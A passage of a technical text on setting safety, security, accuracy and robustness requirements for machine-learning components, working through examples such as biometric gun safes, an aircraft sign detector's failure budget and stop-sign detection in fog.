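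Scholz and colleagues also tested four methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. At the largest offset, the best method flagged about 65% of the inputs and the worst about 5%. The offset was therefore a problem for both the network and the monitors meant to catch its errors. They conclude that such detection may not be enough on its own and recommend combining it with checks elsewhere in the system.

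The experiment supports a separate requirement for robustness. It is weaker evidence for a high minimum security requirement, because Scholz and colleagues state that a security breach can compromise safety but do not test any attacks. Their 95% threshold applies to estimates on a test motor, not to the rate of dangerous failures on the road.

The example also shows that two functions in one car can need different priorities. The rotor network reads electrical signals inside the drive, so a passer-by cannot influence it with a sticker. The road-scene detector takes its input from anything in the street, so it needs much more protection against crafted inputs. Both need protection against forged updates.

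### When the sector gives the wrong answer

The worst credible harm from a faulty fingerprint lock on a gun safe is a child's death, so preventing unauthorized access comes before privacy, even though the lock is a consumer product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 61,000 safes in *Fortress Safe Announces Recall of Biometric Gun Safes* (2023). Owners could believe they had programmed the lock when it was still in a default mode that let other people open it. They reported 39 cases of access with unregistered fingerprints, and a lawsuit alleges that a 12-year-old boy died from a gun taken from one of the safes. CPSC (2025) issued a similar warning about some 183,000 safes of another brand. CPSC's *Biometric Gun Safes Recalled Due to Serious Injury Hazard* announced a further recall of 9,100 safes, with no reported injuries.

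In the two larger cases, CPSC blamed the programming feature, so better fingerprint recognition would not have solved the problem. The three-path ranking does not cover design faults like these. But the harm would be the same if the fingerprint reader matched a child's finger to the owner's print. The lock therefore needs a very low rate of false matches, including for small, wet or dirty fingers, so accuracy and robustness rank alongside security. On a front door, refusing the right person can also be dangerous, because someone may need to get out of a fire.

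Cooking appliances contain functions with very different grades. Yune's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* describes an oven with an internal camera that recognises food and suggests settings. If it mistakes a pie for a pizza, the food burns. More worryingly, one owner reported that the oven had switched itself on at about 2:30 in the morning and grilled at 400°F (about 200°C) for hours. The maker blamed user error, and no owner reported a fire, according to a news report reproduced by CodeProject.

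An unintended start can cause a fire on a conventional cooker. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* cites over 300 reports of people or pets turning the knobs by accident, and about 250 fires. The command that starts the heating therefore needs strict protection against errors and intruders, but the food recogniser can make mistakes as long as it cannot start the heating by itself.

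Accuracy comes first for a factory model that only sorts parts. Although the model is used in heavy industry, its errors mostly cost money. In *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, a discussion paper from the Swiss university ZHAW, Doran (2022) explains that manufacturers accept losing some good parts to avoid passing faulty ones. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day and 100 are faulty. A cautious model that misses 2% of the faulty parts and rejects 5% of the good ones passes two faulty parts and throws away 495 good ones, so the manufacturer would want better accuracy. Robustness matters less with a fixed camera and constant lighting, and an attacker has little to gain beyond sabotage.

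If the parts are brake components, however, the two faulty ones could kill someone a year later. The team has to consider harm outside the factory before deciding that a sorting model is low-risk. Doran puts the usual rate of such misses at 0.5% to 5% and concludes that classifiers with these error rates can advise but should not make the final decision. That seems too strict for cheap brackets but about right for brakes.

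### Severity alone, or severity and likelihood

There is a reasonable case for ranking the paths by severity alone. Estimates of rare events are often wrong, and a team under pressure to save money can always find a reason to call an attack unlikely. Attackers also adapt, so last year's attack rate is a poor guide to next year's. Security scores do not supply that rate. CISA gives one Ecovacs weakness, a Wi-Fi key that an attacker can derive from the serial number, a base score of 6.3 out of 10, which reflects how hard the weakness is to exploit and what an attacker would gain, but not how many people will try.

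However, severity alone cannot rank security, accuracy and robustness for the robot cell or the car, because a failure of any of them can maim or kill. It also gives too much weight to far-fetched cases. An intruder might make a vacuum's battery overheat and burn down a house, so on severity alone the vacuum would need the same security as a car. Most engineers would exclude this case as not credible for a battery with its own hardware cut-off, but to do so they have to judge likelihood.

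Multiplying severity by likelihood is difficult when the harms differ, because it needs a common unit. No calculation can determine how many bumped feet are as bad as one stranger watching a bathroom, so the team has to decide that openly. When the harms are alike, using both factors is clearly better. If a likelihood is a guess, the team can calculate the value at which the order would change, as with the attack every 40 years. If the true likelihood could plausibly be above or below that value, the two paths should get equally strict requirements.

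### Fixed minimums or free trading

An engineer with a limited budget might want to trade security, accuracy and robustness freely against each other, spending each euro where it removes the most risk. In the robot-cell example, halving the errors in unusual conditions prevents 0.6 failures a year, compared with 0.06 for halving the ordinary errors. A rule requiring equal progress on both would waste money and leave workers less safe.

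Attacks account for only 0.048 failures a year because the update password is in place. A team looking for savings could see that low figure and decide to drop the password. Without it, an intruder might disable the camera once a year instead of once in 1,000 years, and 48 entries a year would go unguarded. Free trading works for small changes to a design whose risks the team understands, but it is unreliable when a trade removes the protection on which an estimate depends.

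Fixed minimums prevent such trades, but only if somebody checks compliance. The Korea Consumer Agency tested six robot vacuums against 40 security criteria in 2025. Daum's *‘Top tier’ security?* reports that only the Samsung and LG models met high standards in every category. The Chinese brands had flaws such as forced camera activation and password exposure, despite claiming to comply with EN 303 645, a security standard for connected consumer devices. Asia Business Daily's *Some Robot Vacuum Cleaners Pose Privacy Invasion and Personal Information Leakage Risks* adds that three products did not authenticate users properly. These findings are a reason not to rely on makers' own claims, but hardly a reason to abandon minimums, since a minimum should require protections such as proper authentication.

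Each path should have its own minimum, based on the worst credible harm on that path, with trade-offs allowed only above it. A single minimum for all products would be a mistake because the bracket-sorting model, for example, does not need to work in fog. Laws and standards may require a higher minimum than the team's own calculation.

### Security as a precondition of safety

Some engineers argue that security is a precondition of safety, because an attacker who can change the model can undo every other measure. An example from Doran supports this view. He describes training a network twice on the same public set of handwritten digits, on two similar platforms. The two networks had similar recognition rates but got different digits wrong. Test results therefore apply only to the particular trained model that was tested. If ordinary retraining can change which inputs fail, tests of the original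 model show very little about one that an intruder has altered.

Doran also argues that safety and security both depend on "high integrity", which roughly means that the data, memory and program are what they should be. However, safety and security overlap only partly. Running a safety program on two processors and comparing the results catches a hardware fault in one of them but, like the robot cell's two identical cameras, does not protect against an intruder who replaces the model.

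Grading security by the harm an attack could do avoids two problems with treating it as a precondition for safety. No device is perfectly secure, so the rule, taken literally, would mean that no connected product is ever safe. It also doesn't specify how much security is enough, and would put the same burden on an isolated sorting machine as on a car that receives updates by radio.

The two positions can be reconciled. For any function that can injure someone, the safety evidence is worth little unless the maker can show that the device still runs the tested model. The maker should therefore protect the model and its updates at least as rigorously as the function's safety grade requires, which means strict protection for the robot cell's stop function and stricter protection for a driverless car's detector. The maker can set other security requirements, such as keeping strangers from seeing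 the vacuum's camera images, according to the harm each attack would cause.

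## From a tolerable failure rate to an accuracy requirement

Safety engineers express a tolerable failure rate per hour or per use of a product, but machine-learning engineers measure a detector's errors per image. A team can convert the first into the second in four steps. It sets the tolerable rate for the hazard, decides what share of that rate the model may account for, and turns that share into a failure rate per encounter, such as one person entering a robot cell. It then works out the error rate per image that the model must meet.

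In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center applies all four steps to an aircraft warning system. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. The system warns the pilots if the network detects a sign in enough images. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning. He adapted the example from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*.

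### The model's share of the failure budget

The pilots are supposed to spot the signs themselves, and the warning helps if they are distracted. Losing the warning reduces safety only slightly, so it counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows at most once in 1,000 flight hours.

To divide this budget, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching out below. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add, so the team splits the budget among them. If two independent causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply, so each can be far more common than a cause that is enough by itself.

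In Pai's tree, the warning can fail because of a fault in the cockpit's warning system or in the braking controller, or because the detector misses the sign. Fault trees in aviation normally contain only random hardware failures, but Pai also includes the missed sign, which is a case of insufficient performance. He also corrects Dmitriev and colleagues, who had treated a missing warning as if the system had become unavailable, even though a warning can be missing while every part is working.

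Pai assumes that a flight lasts four hours, so the hourly limit allows 4 failed warnings in 1,000 flights. The tree allots a tenth of this to missed signs, or 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000.

The system has one camera and one detector, so the warning is lost whenever the detector misses a sign. Pai points out that the detector therefore has a stricter target than it would in a design with redundancy. If a second sensor also looked for signs and failed independently of the first, each could miss 1.4% of signs, because both would miss the same sign about 2 times in 10,000 (1.4% of 1.4%).

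Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that part of the budget for random dangerous failures must be reserved for the model's own errors, so the hardware cannot use all of it. For example, the fenceless robot SR-1 has a hardware failure rate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If its maker added a person detector and wanted to keep the total within the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the detector's dangerous failure rate could be at most about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

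Some of the model's share of the tolerable failure rate may have to cover conditions nobody tested it in. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a car that must recognise stop signs on German roads. They allow the recogniser to miss 0.2% of the signs without marking its answer as doubtful. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. Nobody can test all such cases, so the paper assumes the recogniser always fails in them and estimates that they make up 0.05% of uses. This leaves about 0.15% for misses under the specified conditions.

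### From one sign to twelve images

The number of images per sign depends on how early the pilots need the warning. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second. A pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves it 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. The system analyses 12 images in this time, or roughly ten a second.

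The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore overlooks the sign if the detector misses it in 7 or more. Pai assumes that the detector has the same probability *p* of missing the sign in every image, and that the images are independent, meaning that a miss in one makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. The binomial formula then gives the probability of overlooking the sign:

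P(sign overlooked) = Σ C(12, *m*) × *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *m*), summed from *m* = 7 to *m* = 12

Here *m* is the number of images in which the detector misses the sign, and C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose those images from the 12. With *p* = 10%, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. Adding the terms for eight to twelve misses brings the total to 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted 2 in 10,000.

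The probability reaches the permitted value at *p* = 12.4%, the highest miss rate per image that the target allows. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which means the detector needs a recall of at least 0.9 on the test images.

Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. With their values, the binomial formula gives about 4 overlooked signs in 10,000, twice the target.

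A detector can also do well on a small test by luck. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, which is half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000 that it is not. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, gives the number of test images *n*:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²)

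The tolerance ε is 0.012 and the accepted chance δ is 0.001, so the team needs at least 26,393 independent images. If the detector misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images.

This number is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true miss rate is. Pai notes that other methods, such as a normal approximation, could require fewer images. For a miss rate near 10%, that approximation gives about 6,800. With either method, 12 images of the same approach do not count as 12 independent samples.

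The team can also choose the confidence level first and then calculate how many misses it may accept. Kläs and colleagues want to be 99.99% confident that their stop-sign recogniser misses no more than 0.2% of signs. In a test on 100,000 stop-sign images, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but to reach that confidence they accept only results below 149. This calculation does not yet make any allowance for foreign or redesigned signs.

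### Why a modest detector can meet a strict target

A detector that misses the sign in 10% of images would be too poor for a safety function if the system had to decide from a single image. The detector would then have to miss no more than 0.02% of images, a requirement 500 times stricter.

The detector needs to find the sign in only half of the 12 images. At a miss rate of 10%, it misses the sign in 1.2 images on average, so seven misses are very unlikely if the images are independent. If the airport could accept only 2 overlooked signs in a million, a target 100 times stricter, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to about 6%.

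The permitted miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. Requiring seven detections would lower it to about 8%, while accepting five would raise it to about 17%. Accepting a single detection would raise it further, but the system would give far more false warnings. If the detector reports a sign in 5% of images that do not contain one, again independently, a rule of one detection in 12 would produce a false warning on 46% of approaches with no sign, compared with about 1 in 90,000 for a rule of six.

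Pai's requirements cover only missed signs. He acknowledges that they are more optimistic than they should be without limits on false detections.

### When the images are not independent

Successive images of a sign are taken about a tenth of a second and 1.5 metres apart. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next, so the misses will be concentrated on a few signs. Similarly, a detector that misses a motionless worker once is likely to miss him again.

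The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Pai's paper. They use his 12 images and his rule of six detections, and differ only in how the misses are spread across the signs.

| How the misses are spread | Images missed | Signs overlooked per 10,000 | Compared with the target of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs equally hard, misses independent | 10% | 0.5 | A quarter |
| One sign in 1,000 missed in every image, the others as above | 10.1% | 10.5 | 5 times |
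| One sign in five missed in 40% of its images, the others in 2.5% | 10% | 316 | 158 times |
| One sign in ten missed in every image, the others never | 10% | 1,000 | 500 times |

The last row is extreme, but one hopeless sign in 1,000 is quite plausible, because a few signs may be faded, partly covered by snow or mounted against a confusing background. They raise the miss rate per image by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.2-point tolerance of the test with 26,393 images. A detector with this weakness could pass that test and still miss five times as many signs as the target permits.

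The row with one hard sign in five shows that it is enough for some signs to be harder than others. The images of a given sign need not influence each other.

Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series and do not meet the independence condition, though he does not measure how strong the correlation is. He says he uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, not to verify them. The team must test the finished system on realistic, correlated images, and the system must meet every requirement, including the limit of 2 overlooked signs in 10,000.

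This reply works only if the team tests that limit. Pai also argues, correctly, that random misses lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so requirements based on them are the minimum. But a real detector can fall anywhere between random misses and consistent failure, where a miss rate of 10% per image is not enough. A team that checks only that recall is 0.9 has not shown that the system meets its safety target.

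To test the rate per encounter, the team has to record whole approaches and count each one as a single pass or fail. The recordings then contain the same correlation as real use. The team needs about 15,000 independent approaches without an overlooked sign to be 95% confident of meeting the target. The image test takes much less work and is still useful during development, because a detector that clearly fails it is probably not worth testing further.

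Pai also requires that the share of missed images on each approach not exceed 18.7%, or at most two images out of 12. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of images, the detector would exceed this limit on about 11% of approaches, even though it would hardly ever overlook a sign. The limit could help identify approaches to examine more closely, but it is not suitable as a test of safety.

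The team could also write the correlation into the requirement. It might allow the detector to miss 1 sign in 10,000 consistently and reserve the other half of the target for scattered misses. The permitted miss rate per image for the remaining signs would then be about 11%, hardly lower than before. Nearly all the difficulty would be in showing that the detector consistently misses so few signs. To do that, the team would have to search for faded, tilted and badly lit signs instead of collecting more ordinary ones.

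The independence assumption is even more doubtful for a stricter target. Suppose workers enter the robot cell six times an hour, and the factory applies the PL e limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour to the whole stop function, including the model. If the model gets half that budget, it may miss at most one entry in 120 million. Now suppose the camera takes 20 images before the worker comes within reach of the arm, and the system must detect the worker in at least five. Under the binomial formula, the model could have a miss rate of 19% per image and still meet the target.

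No sensible engineer would accept that result, because if just one entry in a million involved a posture or a piece of clothing that the model never recognises, the system would fail at 120 times the tolerable rate. When the tolerable rate is this low, the failure rate depends almost entirely on the few people whom the model consistently misses, and very little on the average miss rate per image.

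### Whether a model can have a failure probability

Some engineers reject the whole calculation. They think software should not be assigned a failure probability because its failures are systematic. Aviation largely follows this view. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developing software to a given level does not establish its failure rate. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, takes a similar position. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* quotes its statement that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data".

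Practice in other industries is less uniform. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, although its numerical targets are meant for random hardware faults. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes an alternative in which each SIL would have a list of required development measures for AI. These measures should be as effective as the existing ones for ordinary software, but this would be hard to check because the standards offer no way to measure effectiveness.

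Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against failure probabilities with examples. One program increases a counter each time it runs, and fails on run 65,536 because the counter overflows. The first 65,535 successes would have given great confidence in it just before it failed. Another program cannot handle 29 February, so it could run for almost four years before failing. In both cases, the chance of failure changes from one run to the next, whereas the usual statistical model assumes it stays constant.

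The counter is a weak objection to a sign detector of the kind Pai describes, because the network stores nothing between images and its output depends only on the current one. The code around the network may still contain a counter, and that code needs the usual software checks. The leap-day example is more serious for trained models, because a new type of scooter or a redesigned sign can suddenly change the failure rate.

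Heidy Khlaaf applied the objection to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, first published in 2023. Besides criticising random-failure measures in general, she argues that the scale of machine-learning models makes it impossible to quantify their new kinds of failure the way engineers do for control systems. For ordinary software, she favours rigorous development methods instead. But she concedes that many of these, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not yet work for trained models, because the design determines how a model learns and not what it learns. Without failure rates or rigorous methods, a factory has little basis for deciding whether a person detector is good enough.

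Defenders of failure probabilities agree that software fails systematically. In a 2016 paper quoted by Daniels and Tudor, Ladkin and Littlewood attribute the randomness to the inputs, since nobody knows when the program will receive one that makes it fail. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, add that a deterministic program is not necessarily predictable.

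Pai expresses the same idea mathematically, defining a model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong. Suppose a detector always misses signs with the setting sun behind them and never misses any others. At an airport where 1% of approaches meet this condition, its failure probability is 1%. At another airport, whose taxiways face west, the same detector's failure probability might be 5%, because the figure depends on both the model and the airport.

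Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, regard the leap-day case as a testing mistake, because tests of a date-dependent program have to sample all the dates on which it will run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples break the conditions of the statistical model, so they do not show that the model is flawed.

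Littlewood and Strigini also explain when a constant failure probability and independent trials are reasonable assumptions. Their example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may have to act only once a year, so one result should have little influence on the next. By this standard, separate approaches to different signs can count as independent trials, but images taken a tenth of a second apart cannot. An airline that passes the same badly lit sign every morning would also have to be careful about treating those approaches as independent.

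The defenders have the better argument on whether a failure probability exists, though knowing that probability does not help anyone find the cause of a failure. Kläs and colleagues therefore require two separate arguments, one that the model meets its numerical target and another that the developers have reduced its errors as far as is reasonably practicable. A team that must make both arguments could not stop at a miss rate of 10% if a week's work on the training images would bring it down to 5%.

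Some failure rates are also too low for anyone to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini agree with their opponents that testing before launch cannot confirm a rate such as one failure in a billion hours. The software in the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed up to one failure in 1,000 demands, because the reactor had other protections, including a hard-wired backup. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this limit.

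Pai's target for a single sign is five times stricter, which still seems achievable. A factory could not test its camera enough to show that it overlooks only one entry in 120 million. The factory would have to change the robot cell, for instance by adding a different kind of sensor or slowing the arm, until the failure rate allowed for the model is high enough to confirm by testing.

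## Robustness requirements from the conditions of use

A miss rate holds only for the conditions in which the team measured it, so a product that will run in other conditions, such as rain or dusk, also needs a robustness requirement. A usable requirement lists the conditions, gives each one a range and states the performance the model must keep over that range, so the team can work out which images to collect and which tests to run. "Works in bad weather" is too vague, because nobody can say which test results would fail to meet it.

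### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts with a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives itself on UK roads by day, in varying weather. When it is 50 metres away, its detector must identify everyone on or within a metre of the crossing. The detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

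The 50 metres allows for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. If braking takes 20 km/h off the speed every second, as assumed, the car would stop in about 25 metres, leaving roughly 1.5 seconds to spare. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the same crossing as an example, and adds that the model's requirement can be less strict if components without machine learning share the task.

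The detector has to perform this well in all its operating conditions, and with foreseeable faults such as a scratched lens. Outside those conditions, the car switches to a fail-safe mode or hands control to a driver.

Gauerhof and colleagues then write 14 requirements for the training and test data. The images must show British types of crossing and the kinds of people who use them, with enough variety in weather, distance and how much of the body is hidden. Each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary. If a label cut off an arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50 cm limit when it did not.

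A public dataset of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe lacked several of the conditions on this list. It contained no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button signals), no fog, no umbrellas, nobody running and nobody with a disability. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on these videos did worst on small, distant figures. It missed 8% of unobstructed pedestrians who were 100 to 200 pixels tall, but 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates.

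In snowy scenes, the miss rate for the smallest figures was lower, at 39%, but the snow in these images was on the ground and none was falling. These images would have counted as evidence of meeting a requirement that specified only "snow".

### The stop-sign example

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the UK's national standards body, Hawkins (2025) works through a longer example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The example follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

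The car's safety analysis starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and works down to single frames, much as Pai does for the taxiing aircraft. Hawkins gives no figures for these steps but states the three resulting requirements. The model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where there is one on the car's path within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The third requirement limits false detections, with a figure of 99% per frame.

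Hawkins combines the three into one score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The model must reach it over all of these conditions:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

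The data requirements follow from this table and from where the car will drive. The images must resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. Each labelled box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The dataset must contain equal numbers of every type of sign and samples of every viable combination of the conditions in the table.

The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team confirms that the camera is comparable and the resolution identical, and removes signs that British roads do not have. It merges the rare warnings about particular animals into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

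Removing German signs from a dataset still leaves it without the British signs that Germany lacks. This gap matters little for stop signs, since the two countries use nearly the same design, but British signs mostly stand on the other side of the road. Gauerhof and colleagues were stricter and rejected their dataset for lacking British crossings.

People who did not develop the model assemble the final test images, which include the extremes of each range and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog is the main worry with this camera, and Hawkins wants the model to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds artificial haze in increasing amounts, and the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

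### Checking the numbers

Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall. The evaluator ranks the model's detections by confidence and counts one as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Further down the list, recall rises as the model detects more signs, and precision usually falls as false detections accumulate. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. With stop signs as the only class, mAP equals average precision.

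A score of 0.90 does not guarantee 95% detection. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, never finds it in the rest and makes no false detections scores exactly 0.90, but it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the requirement allows. Another detector that finds the sign in 95% of frames with a constant precision of 94% would meet the detection requirement but score only 0.89 and fail. Hawkins says the team must justify the threshold against the three original requirements, but testing those requirements directly would be simpler.

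The score also covers every confidence threshold, but the car will run with only one. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, likewise criticize most research on detection in bad weather for reporting mAP but not the miss rate in use. Kurzidem and colleagues consider mAP unsuitable for safety because it obscures critical errors, and they prefer counts of misses and false alarms.

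Overlap between boxes is also a poor measure of position error in metres. Suppose the car estimates the distance to a sign from its size in the image. At 80 metres, a box 5% too narrow and 5% too short still overlaps the true box by 90%, which most evaluators would count as an excellent match. But the car would place the sign about 84 metres away, an error of more than 4 metres when the limit is 1.2 metres.

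The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the model must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. More likely, it means that the model must detect nothing in at least 99% of frames without a sign. At 30 frames a second, that would allow up to 18 false detections a minute.

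The car waits for several frames to agree before it brakes, so it would not brake 18 times a minute. If it needed three matching frames in a row and the errors were independent, it would make one false stop in about nine hours. But a red advertising board stays in view for many frames, so these errors are not independent. The team should also set a limit on false stops per hour, measured after the confirmation step.

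The listed conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly over 43 classes, each class would have about 1,200, fewer than one per combination. Some combinations cannot occur, but any serious attempt to cover the rest will consist largely of artificial images, so the results will depend on how realistic those images are.

The haze level is also hard to interpret. Hawkins uses the method from *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which mixes each pixel with a uniform haze colour. At a level of 0.5, half of every pixel's value comes from the haze. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the same haze level corresponds to different fog densities at different distances. In a standard model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of it remains. For a sign 80 metres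 away, a haze level of 0.5 means a visibility of about 350 metres. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the level at the same sign would be 0.91, far beyond what the tested model passed.

Paterson and colleagues built DeepCert for classifiers, which name the sign in a small cropped picture without having to find it in a street scene. Their experiments include a "model 3B", which recognises speed-limit signs and is scored on accuracy. Hawkins also calls his chosen model "Model 3b". If the haze result comes from those experiments, it does not measure the mAP of a stop-sign detector. The example would still illustrate the procedure, but the 0.5 would not be evidence that such detectors work in fog.

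Hawkins expects several rounds of this work in a real project. Testing may lead the engineers to renegotiate the requirement so that the car only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

### Choosing the range

Requirements that use "low", "medium" and "high" can't be tested until those levels have units. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) define measurable levels for a self-parking car. They start with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, use a fault tree to trace which conditions could cause it, and divide each condition into measurable bands. For example, moderate rain is 0.25 to 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest fog has a visibility below 60 metres.

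A decision tree (an algorithm that learns if-then rules) then refines the limits, using simulated drives to identify the conditions in which the car is safe. An engineer needs to review its rules. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the rules place the car within its limits up to 44 km/h, outside them from 44 to 57 km/h, and within them again above 57 km/h if the rain is below 1.84 cm an hour. This probably reflects gaps in the simulated drives, since driving faster does not make a car safer.

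Field data show which values occur and how often. A factory can log the light in a robot cell for a year, and a car maker can use weather records. Published standards can also supply some values. Kurzidem and colleagues cite standards on body measurements and collaborative robots for their limits on human movement, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. But records contain only what somebody decided to measure. Kurzidem and colleagues found that their detectors struggled with people hidden behind the boxes they carry, people bending down to tie a shoe, and unusual clothing such as fire suits. Light measurements would not show these problems, so the team extends its list of conditions whenever testing reveals a new weakness.

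A range can also come from what people can see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. They had altered the pictures in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and changes of brightness, and measured each alteration on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. People's answers became significantly worse at 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour changes.

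Up to that point, a model's accuracy must not fall, and its answers must stay as consistent as they are after minimal changes. The second requirement can be checked without correct labels, so a team can use any images it has. None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many failed narrowly. Noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 99.5% to 99.1%. The worst result for changes in contrast was a fall from 99% to 91%, on a collection of very small images.

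This method suits Hawkins's demand that the car match a competent driver, and it keeps developers from choosing a range that their model happens to pass. But the thresholds hold only for one task and one kind of image. With the very small images, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a different camera may require a new experiment. A fifth of a second is much less time than a driver usually has, which probably makes the range too narrow. Because the requirement averages over the range, good results in light frost can hide failures in heavy frost.

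A camera in a robot cell should not be judged by the standard of human sight. The usual alternative is a light barrier, which works in complete darkness, so a factory that replaces one with a camera should not accept a camera that fails whenever a person could not see.

Many researchers instead use worst-case pixel bounds, which measure how far every pixel can change, in the most damaging pattern, before the model gives a wrong answer. Paterson and colleagues compared these bounds with resistance to haze for two small classifiers of speed-limit signs. On one image, the first classifier withstood pixel changes of only 0.002 and the second withstood 0.006, yet the first withstood more haze (0.62 against 0.53). On another image, their pixel bounds were equal, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other. Pixel bounds are useful against an attacker who can choose the pattern, but they are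 a poor guide to how a model will handle weather.

DeepCert can also prove mathematically that haze up to a given level will not change the network's answer for a given image. For the 30 images Paterson and colleagues checked this way, proof and ordinary testing gave the same limit. Each proof covers only uniform haze on one image, so it does not show how the network would handle real fog on a different road.

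Their experiments also show how a robustness test can mislead. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on recognition of one class of speed sign, even at the maximum level, because both of the best classifiers chose that class when shown a picture of solid haze. A haze test therefore needs images without signs, to check that the model reports no sign.

For most products, robustness requirements should be based first on field data, which show the conditions the product will meet. Where the product takes over a person's task, the minimum requirement can then be based on human sight.

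### How detectors perform outside clear daylight

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 street images taken on clear days and tested them, without adjustment, on 3,134 images of real fog, rain, snow and night. The largest loss was at night, when mAP fell by up to 62.9% of its clear-weather value. The weakest detector overall kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

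The test images came from a different collection, so streets and cameras changed along with the weather, and part of the drop in performance may not be due to fog or darkness. Some groups were also very small, with only 23 buses in the fog images and 22 trucks in the night images. Still, the experiment resembles what happens when a company trains a model on data that is easy to collect and then sells the product everywhere.

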